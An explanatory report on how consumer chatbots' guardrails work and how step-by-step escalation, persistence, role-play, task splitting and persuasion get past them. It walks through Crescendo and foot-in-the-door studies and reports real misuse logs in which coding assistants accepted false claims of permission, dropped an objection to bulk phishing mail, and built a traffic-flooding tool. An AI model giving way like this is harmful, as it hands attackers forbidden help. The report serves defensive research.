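# How reliably consumer chatbots refuse harmful requests when users escalate step by step (2026)

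## What a chatbot's guardrails consist of

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are consumer chatbots, apps in which anyone can type a question and get a written reply. Each app runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that provide the apps publish rules on what their chatbots may not help with, such as building weapons or writing malware. A guardrail is any measure that stops a chatbot from giving harmful help, whether the provider trained it into the model or added it around the model. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give what its rules forbid.

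No provider has fully prevented jailbreaks. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, partly because such systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. The remaining questions are how often the guardrails hold and how much effort it takes to get past them.

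### One message and the layers it meets

To take a harmless example, suppose a provider has forbidden its chatbot to reveal how stage magicians appear to saw a person in half, and a user asks how the trick works.

The app places a system prompt before the user's question. This is text, normally hidden from the user, in which the provider sets out how the chatbot should behave. In this example, it might include a line about keeping magicians' secrets. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, the provider can rewrite it without retraining the model, even in the middle of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically add instructions to the prompt when its detectors flag a possible attempt to produce, say, spam. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from replying.

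The next guardrail is the model's own training. A model that has only learned to continue text will tend to follow a request for a secret with the secret. Providers therefore train it further, using example conversations and a scoring system that rewards the replies they want, until it usually refuses forbidden requests. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't give the software a list of banned questions to check.

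Around the model sit classifiers, which are separate models that score prompts, replies or whole conversations for harm. Anthropic makes its classifiers out of specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude and runs several at once, each watching for a different kind of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 2026, describes two arrangements in some detail:

- In higher-risk uses, one set of classifiers reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is on its way, the app pauses the reply on the user's screen and a second check examines the text. The reply then either resumes or ends there.
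- In all conversations, a fast classifier checks whether the messages touch on certain topics. It passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones.

The topics in question are biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a narrower range than a reader might assume. Anthropic concentrates its strictest safeguards in a similar way. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest release is one underlying model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access. For questions about violence or drugs, chatbots probably rely more on the model's training and the system prompt.

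A chatbot may not refuse a query even when a classifier flags it. When Anthropic launched an earlier version in June 2026, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics instead. The company said this would affect under 5% of sessions on average, and accepted that some of those queries would be harmless.

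The last layer acts on the user's account and works more slowly than the others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. If they find a serious breach, the company bans the user, including any other accounts the same person holds. If they see an imminent and credible danger to others, it notifies the police. Users can appeal. Anthropic also warns, suspends or bans users, and its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals against bans and 1,700 overturned bans.

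Instead of banning users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of their requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra. Two people who type the same words into the same app can therefore face different guardrails, and test results may depend on whether the tester has a new account or a long record of attempted jailbreaks.

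Account review matters for step-by-step requests because it can detect a pattern that no single message reveals. OpenAI relies on this in its reasoning about biological weapons. It is less worried about one harmful reply getting through one safeguard because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps and could be caught at each one. That reasoning is plausible for a long technical project but much less reassuring when the user needs only a single answer.

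### Flat refusals and safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why the company moved away from this. In one test, o3, an older OpenAI model, received two prompts that asked for the same technical information, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more suspicious. It answered the first in full and refused the second. In the magic example, such a model might answer a carpentry question about the dimensions of a cabinet with room for two people but refuse "how do they fake it?"

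Their alternative is to judge the reply instead of the user. The aim is what they call a safe completion, a reply that helps as far as the rules allow and leaves out the rest. The training examples come from a model that receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, reasons about them, and chooses between a direct answer, a high-level answer without usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. A second model filters out the unsafe results. The researchers then train the chatbot to produce the same reasoning and reply without seeing the policy.

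The next stage scores the chatbot's own replies. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

To illustrate with made-up numbers, a full exposure of the trick might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. The reply "I can't help with that" scores 1 for safety but perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness, and earns 0.1. A reply that tells the history of the illusion, explains why it withholds the method and recommends a magic course might earn 0.7. Training pushes the model towards the third kind of reply. If a user states a harmful aim outright, however, the policy calls for a refusal even if the information itself would be allowed.

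Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which look legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in enough detail. The two models were about equally safe on openly malicious prompts. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the comparison was well controlled, and the company built the method into GPT-5 in August 2025. Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the refusal and steers the surrounding text towards explanations and alternatives.

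Safe completions make refusals harder to count because, at a glance, they can look much like partial compliance, in which the chatbot warns or declines but still gives some of the forbidden content. A four-paragraph reply that opens with an apology may contain only permitted material, or it may include some forbidden content as well.

### Why the same question can get two answers

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The model itself keeps no running record of what it has agreed to or declined. When the user sends a fifth message, the app hands the model the system prompt, the four earlier messages, the four earlier replies and the new message, and the model works out a continuation of the whole thing. (Very long conversations may exceed what the model can take in, and some apps then shorten them.)

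The chatbot's own replies become part of its input. If it has spent three turns on the history of the illusion, the construction of the cabinet and the posture of the magician's assistant, it is now continuing a text in which a helpful expert explains a trick. An earlier refusal is also in the input, but only as more text, and the model doesn't have to repeat it.

Chance also affects whether a model refuses. The model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. If "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has a 95% chance of opening the reply and "The" has a 5% chance, about one user in twenty gets a reply that starts with "The". Each token affects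 the probabilities of those after it, so that reply may well continue with "secret is in the cabinet". Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, which shifts some of the randomness to that earlier stage but doesn't remove it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random sampling affects whether a model refuses. He put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed (the number that determines the random draws). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got more than one label over the 20 runs. At the highest temperature, 13–24% did over five runs. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5–12% still did, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware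 and partly because the labelling model was inconsistent.

These models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones behind the big apps, so the percentages do not carry over to those apps, though the mechanism does. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to the 15 prompts about self-harm hardly changed. Larsen attributes this to models wavering where the boundary of harm is unclear.

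Random draws also complicate the standard measure of jailbreaks, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader judges to have obtained the forbidden content. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. The same guardrail can therefore have an attack success rate of 2% or 64%, depending on whether the rate is calculated per attempt or per set of 50 attempts. OpenAI accounts for this in its multi-turn jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. When *n* attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

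### The app and the developer interface

Companies also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Researchers often test models through the API because they can automate thousands of conversations. These tests may lack some of the filters and account rules in the app that the public uses, and the provider's own system prompt is usually missing. Responsibility for safeguards also shifts toward developers, and Anthropic advises them to consider building their own.

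Anthropic has published figures that isolate the effect of the system prompt. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports tests of the company's models both on the bare API and with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app. The tests were single-turn, meaning they sent one prompt and judged one reply, and they covered seven languages and 16 policy areas. They used a set of harmful prompts and a set of sensitive but legitimate ones, the latter to check for over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

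| Model | Harmless replies to harmful prompts, API | Same, with claude.ai prompt | Over-refusals, API | Same, with claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

A one-page hidden system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%, a factor of eleven. For Opus 5, the factor was two and a half. Every model also refused more legitimate requests with the prompt than without it, though still very few. An attack success rate measured through the API can therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the app, and no fixed factor converts one to the other. The claude.ai columns are not a full test of the app either, because Anthropic left out the real-time classifiers and monitoring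 it uses in production.

### What "reliable" would mean

People who call a guardrail reliable may have any of four properties in mind.

One property is refusing the same question, in the same words, every time it is asked in a new conversation. Larsen's experiment is evidence only about this property. Refusing a request however it is worded is a separate property, since a model could refuse one wording a thousand times and still answer the first rephrasing. o3 lacked this second property when it answered the engineering exercise but refused a nearly identical one.

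To refuse across turns, a guardrail must hold late in a conversation as well as at the start. Checking this requires a multi-turn test, in which the tester continues the conversation and adapts to the replies. When Anthropic ran such tests on Fable 5.1, with another Claude model playing the user, its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They did not find this to be pervasive, but single-turn tests would not have revealed it.

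Finally, a guardrail that holds in one model may not hold in another, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Users can switch apps, and providers replace models every few months, not always with stricter ones. On the bare API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to harmful prompts slightly less often than Fable 5 had. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

A chatbot could score perfectly on all four by refusing everything, so refusal rates mean little without over-refusal rates. OpenAI said that some of the higher jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

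## What escalation looks like, and how it differs from asking again

Escalation means moving over several turns from acceptable requests towards a forbidden one, with each step building on the chatbot's earlier replies. A guardrail that stops a blunt opening question can still fail against escalation, because the user may never ask the blunt question.

A user who escalates gets many more replies from the model than a user who asks once, and each reply is another chance for the model to fail to refuse. Escalation may still be a stronger technique than simply asking again, as most papers on the subject treat it. What a provider should fix depends on why escalation works. If it works only because it gives the user more chances, the provider needs more consistent refusals and perhaps a limit on retries. If the build-up itself changes the model's answer, the provider needs guardrails that assess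 the whole conversation.

### A novel's ending in five turns

Suppose a publisher offers a chatbot about a new detective novel, in which someone steals a violin from a country house. The instructions in its system prompt are to discuss the book freely but never reveal the ending. When a user asks who took the violin, the bot declines.

Another user starts by asking what the book is about. The bot describes the house, the theft and the guests, as the publisher wants it to. The user asks which characters the author draws most carefully, and the bot picks the detective and the housekeeper. The user asks for more about the housekeeper, so the bot mentions her kindness to the guests and an afternoon she never fully accounts for. In the fourth message, the user asks what the author does with that afternoon later on. This is a question about craft, and a decent answer has to admit that the afternoon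 becomes important near the end. Finally, the user requests a short paragraph for a book club on how a second reading changes one's view of the housekeeper. The bot writes that her early kindness looks calculated once the reader knows where she was, which tells the user that she took the violin.

The user doesn't ask for the ending in any of the five messages. A filter that checks them one at a time receives a question about the plot, two about characters, one about technique and a request from a book club. The bot probably gets all of these every day from people who have finished the book. The last message depends on the word "her", which is unclear without the rest of the conversation. The bot also mentioned the housekeeper and her afternoon first, and the user only followed up on what it had written.

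It is hard to say where the bot should have stopped. A refusal at the fourth turn would annoy people who want to discuss how the book works, but by the fifth turn the bot has already given away most of the answer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the general problem as harm that an attacker spreads across turns, so that each message looks fairly benign on its own. For the same reason, *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that classifies whole conversations instead of single messages.

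### Techniques that resemble escalation

In a single-prompt jailbreak, the user makes the whole attempt in one message. For example, the user might write that the publisher has lifted the ban on spoilers and then ask who took the violin. Even if the trick is clever, that message contains everything a filter needs to recognise it.

A user can also just repeat the question. "Who took the violin?" becomes "Come on, who took it?" and then "I really need to know who took it." The user makes the same request each time without building on the chatbot's replies. Researchers call this persistence when it happens within one conversation and resampling when each try starts a new one, and the two work quite differently.

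Role-play changes the setting of the request. The user asks the bot to play the novelist, who is drunk at a party and wants to talk about the last chapter. This can fit in one message, so it isn't escalation in itself, although a user could spend six turns describing the party before asking the novelist to speak.

The fourth technique is to split the task over separate conversations. The user asks in one where each guest was at four o'clock, in another when the violin disappeared, and in a third which rooms connect to the music room. The user then combines the answers and solves the case without the chatbot. Each conversation is harmless throughout, and none contains the solution.

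Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed the research up to August 2026 and found 45 methods of multi-turn attack. They sorted the methods by how the attacker organises the harmful aim, to establish how much a defender has to see. Some methods build up a dialogue, as in the housekeeper example. Others revise the plan after each refusal, explore several branches of a conversation and keep the promising ones, or split the task between conversations. Many combine these approaches. A monitor that reads whole conversations could catch the housekeeper questions, but it would miss the questions about clocks and rooms unless it also linked the user's separate chats.

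### Crescendo and its successors

The best-known version of escalation is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024. Each message looks harmless and refers to the model's previous reply, and the conversation gradually moves towards something the model would normally refuse to write. Crescendo needs no access to the model's internals, and a person can often carry it out by hand.

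MHJ ("multi-turn human jailbreaks"), a dataset of conversations in which human testers got models to break their rules, came out the same year. According to *M2S* (2025), a paper on turning such conversations into single prompts, the testers succeeded on over 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Automated single-prompt attacks had success rates below 10% against strong defences.

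The comparison behind this gap, a popular argument for multi-turn testing, changes two things at once. The human attacks had more turns, and a person could read a refusal and think about what to try next. Li and colleagues report that MHJ's testers also explored more than one branch of a conversation, which gave them extra tries. This work took skilled people a lot of time, and researchers have since automated it by having a second model play the user.

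Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied the internal workings of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to see why Crescendo works. They recorded the model's activations on thousands of harmless and harmful single-turn exchanges and trained a small classifier, known as a probe, that told the two apart with over 99% accuracy.

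Next they took five successful Crescendo conversations. In each, they kept the final, harmful reply word for word and varied only how many of the earlier turns the model received with it. The more turns they included, the less of the reply the probe classed as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first extra turn.

Five conversations with one small model are weak evidence about ChatGPT, and a probe trained only on single-turn exchanges may misread long ones. But the model's defences also handled single prompts better than long conversations. The team attacked a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier tests by the inventors of circuit breakers, single-prompt attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54% of the time,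 according to an automated grader that the team sometimes disagreed with.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then pasted each conversation, up to the last question, into a single user message. The probe's readings were almost the same, and the request generally still worked. This makes sense because an app sends the model the whole conversation as one text. The attacker needs separate turns mainly to get the model to write the earlier replies. A user of the detective bot who could already write those replies would not need the bot.

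### Escalation against persistence

A test that compares ten turns of escalation with one direct question is not very informative, because ten turns of anything might do better than one. Li and colleagues added the missing comparison. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set, JailbreakBench, and put them to four models in three ways:

- They asked for the forbidden content directly, once.
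- They asked, and after each refusal another model slightly rephrased the request and tried again, up to ten times, without any harmless build-up.
- They used an automated escalation method called foot-in-the-door, which starts from safe, related topics and makes the questions gradually more sensitive, with a limit of ten turns.

GPT-4o graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A request counted as a success if at least one reply scored 4 or more. The last column of the table is calculated from the "asked once" column rather than measured in the experiment. The next paragraphs explain the calculation.

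| Model | Asked once | Rephrased repeats | Escalation | Most that ten independent tries could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating the request barely raised the success rate on any of the models, while escalation raised it a great deal, from 12% to 71% on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that the way the conversation is organised has an effect beyond that of the number of queries.

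The rival explanation is luck, since random sampling gives every new try another chance. For independent tries at 12% each, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − 0.88ᵏ

The chance of at least one success is 12% with one try, 47% with five and 72% with ten. Ten independent tries without any build-up would therefore roughly match the 71% that escalation achieved.

Yet when Li and colleagues repeated the request, they reached only 18%, which is what the formula gives for about one and a half tries. One likely reason is that they repeated it in the same conversation rather than in ten new ones. Each refusal stayed in the model's input, and a model tends to refuse again when its input is full of refusals.

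The other reason is that 12% is an average over 100 different requests. If GPT-4o always answered 12 of them and never answered the other 88, the success rate would stay at 12% however many times a user asked. If half of the requests had a 24% chance on each try and the rest had none, the average would still be 12%, but ten tries would raise the success rate to 47%, compared with 72% if every request had a 12% chance. Real models are somewhere in between. In Larsen's experiment with small models, about three quarters of harmful prompts got the same label in all 20 runs.

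When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, retries succeed at most as often as the formula gives. (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is concave in *p*, so its average over many requests is at most its value at the average *p*.) The formula is therefore a ceiling on the success rate from retries alone. A rate well above the ceiling would show that escalation does something that retries cannot, while a rate below it could come from either escalation or retries. In the table, only Llama-3.3-70B is above the ceiling, by four requests out of 100, which could easily be noise.

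So Li and colleagues have shown that escalation beats nagging. They have not shown that it beats closing the chat and starting again.

### Does the order of the questions matter?

A second experiment in the same paper tests the build-up more directly. Li and colleagues took questions labelled by how malicious they were and asked the model a series of them before one of 50 harmful final questions. In the rising order, each question was more malicious than the one before. In the flat order, all of them were mild. In the shuffled order, mild and malicious questions came in no particular sequence. All three orders had the same number of turns, so extra tries can't explain a difference between them.

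| Model | Rising | Flat | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising order did best on all seven models, but in their figures it tied for first on three of them. The order hardly mattered for Qwen2 and Mistral, which complied with nearly everything. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked as well as rising ones, and only the shuffled order did badly. Perhaps an early malicious question triggered refusals that stayed in the conversation. Gemma's results for the rising and shuffled orders differ by three final questions.

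On the remaining model, Llama-3, the rising order beat both alternatives by 17 or 18 questions out of 50. This is the paper's clearest sign that a gradual build-up can matter in itself, but it comes from only one model.

None of the models in either experiment is current. Vicuna dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and most of the others date from 2024. Testing them is fine for studying how an attack works, but it gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed in an app today.

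### Fewer tries and stricter graders

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) included a newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with the original papers' settings and up to 50 messages per request, then with at most ten messages per attack and no restarts.

An attack that succeeds because it gets many tries should succeed less often when tries are limited. Three of the five attacks did. On GPT-5, the success rate of one fell from 81% to 46% and that of another from 57% to 32%. Crescendo and foot-in-the-door held up much better. Crescendo's success rate went from 74% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 24% to 25% on GPT-5. These results suggest that luck doesn't fully explain Crescendo's success, unless its original settings rarely used more than ten messages.

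Luck still plays a part. When Zhang and colleagues ran complete Crescendo-style conversations several times with different random draws, the share of requests that succeeded at least once went up, so an attacker can improve the odds by repeating the whole escalation.

Zhang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the size of the effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. On GPT-4o, foot-in-the-door succeeded 87% of the time according to the grader its inventors used. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the cases that three different graders all rated a success, the rate fell to 18%. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74% to 65%.

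Li and colleagues used yet another grader, so we don't know how much of their 71% would remain under the same check. They used that grader for all three of their conditions, which makes the comparison fairer, but a lenient grader could still favour escalation. After a long build-up, a reply contains a lot of on-topic material that a grader could mistake for success, even if it stops short of what the attacker wanted, while a flat refusal contains little such material.

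Under the strictest conditions, with ten messages and three graders in agreement, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of requests with GPT-4o and 18% with the newer GPT-5.

Other comparisons point in different directions:

- *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and credits the gradual steering of the conversation. The ceiling for five independent tries at 35% is 88%, so luck could account for all of it.
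- *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by trial and error to make another AI agent misuse its tools. It peaked at 73% when it could send one message and 77% when it could send three. These were agents with tools, though, and the attacks were short commands with little build-up to speak of.
- *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each for single prompts and multi-turn dialogues with the same kinds of harmful aim, and the dialogues did better. In the categories where single prompts had done worst, dialogues of six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. Since the comparison picks out the weakest results for single prompts, that figure probably flatters the dialogues, but the overall advantage is harder to put down to retries.

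A cleaner test would keep the wording of the forbidden question the same and vary only what comes before it: a gradual build-up, an equally long chat about something else, or nothing. The testers would run each version many times in new conversations and score only the reply to the final question, so that every version gets the same number of chances. If success depends only on luck, the chatbot should answer the question equally often in all three versions.

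The clearest evidence that escalation differs from asking again would come from requests that a model always refuses without a build-up but sometimes answers after one. Retrying can't explain those answers if the chance of success without a build-up is zero.

### A small agreement first

A group led from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has run experiments close to this design. One of its members is Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his list of persuasion principles. One of these principles, commitment, is that a person who has agreed to something small is more likely to agree to something bigger. Salespeople have long used it, and the foot-in-the-door attack is named after their technique.

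*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. One forbidden but harmless request was to call the user a jerk. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly, and 100% of the time after it had called the user a bozo at their request.

The user asked for the word "jerk" only once in each version, so extra tries can't explain the difference. The persuasive version did have an additional turn, but another part of the study suggests that the content of that turn made the difference. In that part, the user first asked for help with an unspecified task and said there was no hurry. Even after agreeing to help, the model called the user a jerk only 13% of the time, compared with 85% when the user claimed that there were only 60 seconds left.

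Meincke and colleagues do not claim to know why this happens, but they suggest that models pick up human habits from human writing, in which people tend to follow through on their commitments. Another possible explanation is simpler and doesn't require the model to have anything like a sense of commitment. Once the model has written "You're a bozo!", its input contains an example of a user requesting an insult and getting one, which makes "You're a jerk!" a very natural continuation.

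The group repeated the work on three newer models that reason before they reply, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations in which the user asked how to make a regulated substance. Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a rise of 16 percentage points, compared with about 40 in the earlier study. Every principle raised compliance on every model, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations.

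Commitment was again very effective. When the user first asked about an easier, related substance and the model answered, compliance with the real request rose from 47% to 83%.

Neither figure is typical of harmful requests. The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because a request that always fails or always succeeds leaves no room for persuasion to show. They also warn against ranking the principles by these results, since a lot depended on how they worded each prompt. And they had no version in which the user first asked an unrelated question, so the effect of the small agreement is still mixed up with the effect of having chemistry in the conversation. (For an escalating user, of course, either will do.)

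If each try succeeds 47% of the time, the formula for retries gives a success rate of at most 72% for two independent tries and at most 85% for three. Getting a small agreement first therefore worked at least as well as three fresh attempts at the same question. That is a real advantage, but for borderline requests like these, a user might do about as well by opening a few new chats.

### What attackers type

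Real attackers seem to manage with simpler methods than the often elaborate attacks tested in laboratories. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had left on computers. The logs came from programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so they show more about the misuse of coding assistants than of chat apps. They also cover only people who got far enough to leave interesting files, and Talos gives no overall success rate.

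Talos found that users mostly tried to get past the guardrails by simply claiming to have permission, and it found no sophisticated tricks. Users wrote that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a programme that pays for reports of software flaws. The model often accepted these claims without proof. One user stored a general permission in the assistant's memory, so it applied to every later session. Some split risky jobs over several sessions and files, as in the example of the clocks and rooms.

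This fits an earlier study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on a range of complexity measures and found no significant difference. As models improved, users kept trying to jailbreak them at about the same rate, but the models' replies became less toxic.

The models in the Talos logs did not always comply. Some required evidence of authorization, and one user switched from a model that kept objecting to one without guardrails. In other cases, the objections did not last. The assistant told a man who wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses that his plan was close to phishing. When he replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the assistant dropped its objection and offered an explanation for why the lists' names suggested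 otherwise.

The case most like escalation involved a user with little programming knowledge who wanted software to flood websites with traffic. He first said he was testing the protection of his own home network. The assistant asked some questions about the target and then built the tool. Over the next several requests, it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which he insisted were his own virtual machines. The assistant then objected and kept objecting as he repeatedly tried to persuade it, but he already had a basic version of the tool.

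## Why guardrails may weaken as questions become more specific

Escalating conversations often move from general questions to specific ones. The user of the detective bot began with the plot and by the fourth message was asking about one character's unexplained afternoon. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026), an article about researchers who posed as troubled teenagers, describes protections that falter when conversations turn "dark, emotional, and specific". But the mood, subject and level of detail all changed together in those chats, so they can't show how much specificity, meaning how narrow and detailed a request is, weakens guardrails by itself.

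### Two kinds of narrow question

The detective bot is not allowed to reveal who stole the violin. Suppose a user asks it what time the last train leaves the village. The question is narrow and, taken alone, has nothing to do with the theft, although the answer clears one of the suspects. Another user asks which door the thief used and where the thief hid the violin. That question is just as narrow, but it is explicitly about the solution.

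People might call both questions "more specific" than "who took the violin?", but the bot would answer them for different reasons. It might answer the train question because nothing connects that question with the forbidden subject. If it answers the question about the door, it has failed to detect a plain warning or failed to act on it. Explaining one failure therefore doesn't explain the other.

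How specific a message is also doesn't determine how harmful it is. "I want to hurt a lot of people" is alarming despite being vague, and a very specific question about the melting point of butter is harmless.

### Refusing the whole and answering the parts

The argument that narrow questions get past guardrails is about questions like the one about the train. It has three premises:

1. Guardrails respond to signs that the user means harm.
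2. A narrow factual question carries fewer of these signs than a request for the whole project.
3. A person can break a harmful project down into narrow factual questions.

If all of these are true, a chatbot may refuse the project and then answer every question that the project consists of.

Guardrails do respond to signs of intent, but unevenly. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use to three versions of GPT-5 through the API. They then repeated the prompts with a harmless-sounding reason for asking. For eating disorders, the excuse raised the share of harmful replies from 18% to 34% on GPT-5 and from 58% to 83% on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.2, the newest of the three, the share went from 54% to 52%, and the excuse didn't help on the other two subjects either. (Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which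 makes a competing chatbot for mental health, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour one version of GPT-5 over another.)

A model can also recognise harmful intent and help anyway. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before they reply. The models were almost always right when asked to pick out harmful requests, but they gave harmful replies far more often than ordinary chat models that were equally good at spotting such requests. In one case, a model described a request for a sexist email as unethical in its reasoning, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it.

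A narrower question does not always carry fewer signs of a harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, none of which contained the whole request. Some fragments still hinted at the aim, and models asked to do the splitting sometimes refused. The fragments had to contain enough information for another model to work out the aim. Real users already know their aim, so their questions can be more innocent than those in the benchmark.

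Splitting a harmful project into smaller questions works best when the project mainly involves looking things up. It works less well when the project requires practical skill, or when the user doesn't know what to ask. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks more readily when the tasks are split into a series of harmless-looking steps.

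The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the three premises leave out, which is that the chatbot judges each question by itself.

### What an earlier remark is worth

Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot the same innocuous question, and 100 of them want to use the answer to hurt someone. Nothing in the question distinguishes those 100 from the rest.

Now suppose that some of the 10 million made a certain remark earlier in the conversation, and that this remark is 1,000 times likelier from a person who means harm. Say half of the 100 made it, compared with one in 2,000 of everyone else. That is 50 dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones, so the probability that a user who made the remark means harm is about 1%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

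odds after the remark = odds before × 1,000 = (1 / 99,999) × 1,000 ≈ 1 / 100

A system that judges only the last question ignores the remark, so its estimate stays at 1 in 100,000. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) makes a similar point about jailbreak detectors that score only one prompt.

The numbers are invented, and even with them it isn't obvious that the chatbot should refuse. If it refuses everyone who made the remark, it turns away 99 harmless people for each dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that the user means harm, *H* the harm that a refusal would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless user. A refusal is worthwhile when

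*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At 1%, *H* has to be more than 99 times as large as *C*. At 1 in 100,000, it has to be more than 99,999 times as large. If the answer could help someone kill, the earlier remark may well justify a refusal. If the worst outcome is a spoiled novel, or if the answer is in every library, it probably doesn't. (A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question or give part of an answer, so it has more than two options.)

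The last question can also be evidence. Anyone might ask about a train, so that question barely changes the odds that the user means harm. But some questions are so specific that hardly anyone with an innocent purpose would need the answer, and these raise the odds, as the remark did. A narrower question can therefore make the user look either more or less suspicious.

### Helpfulness and gaps in safety training

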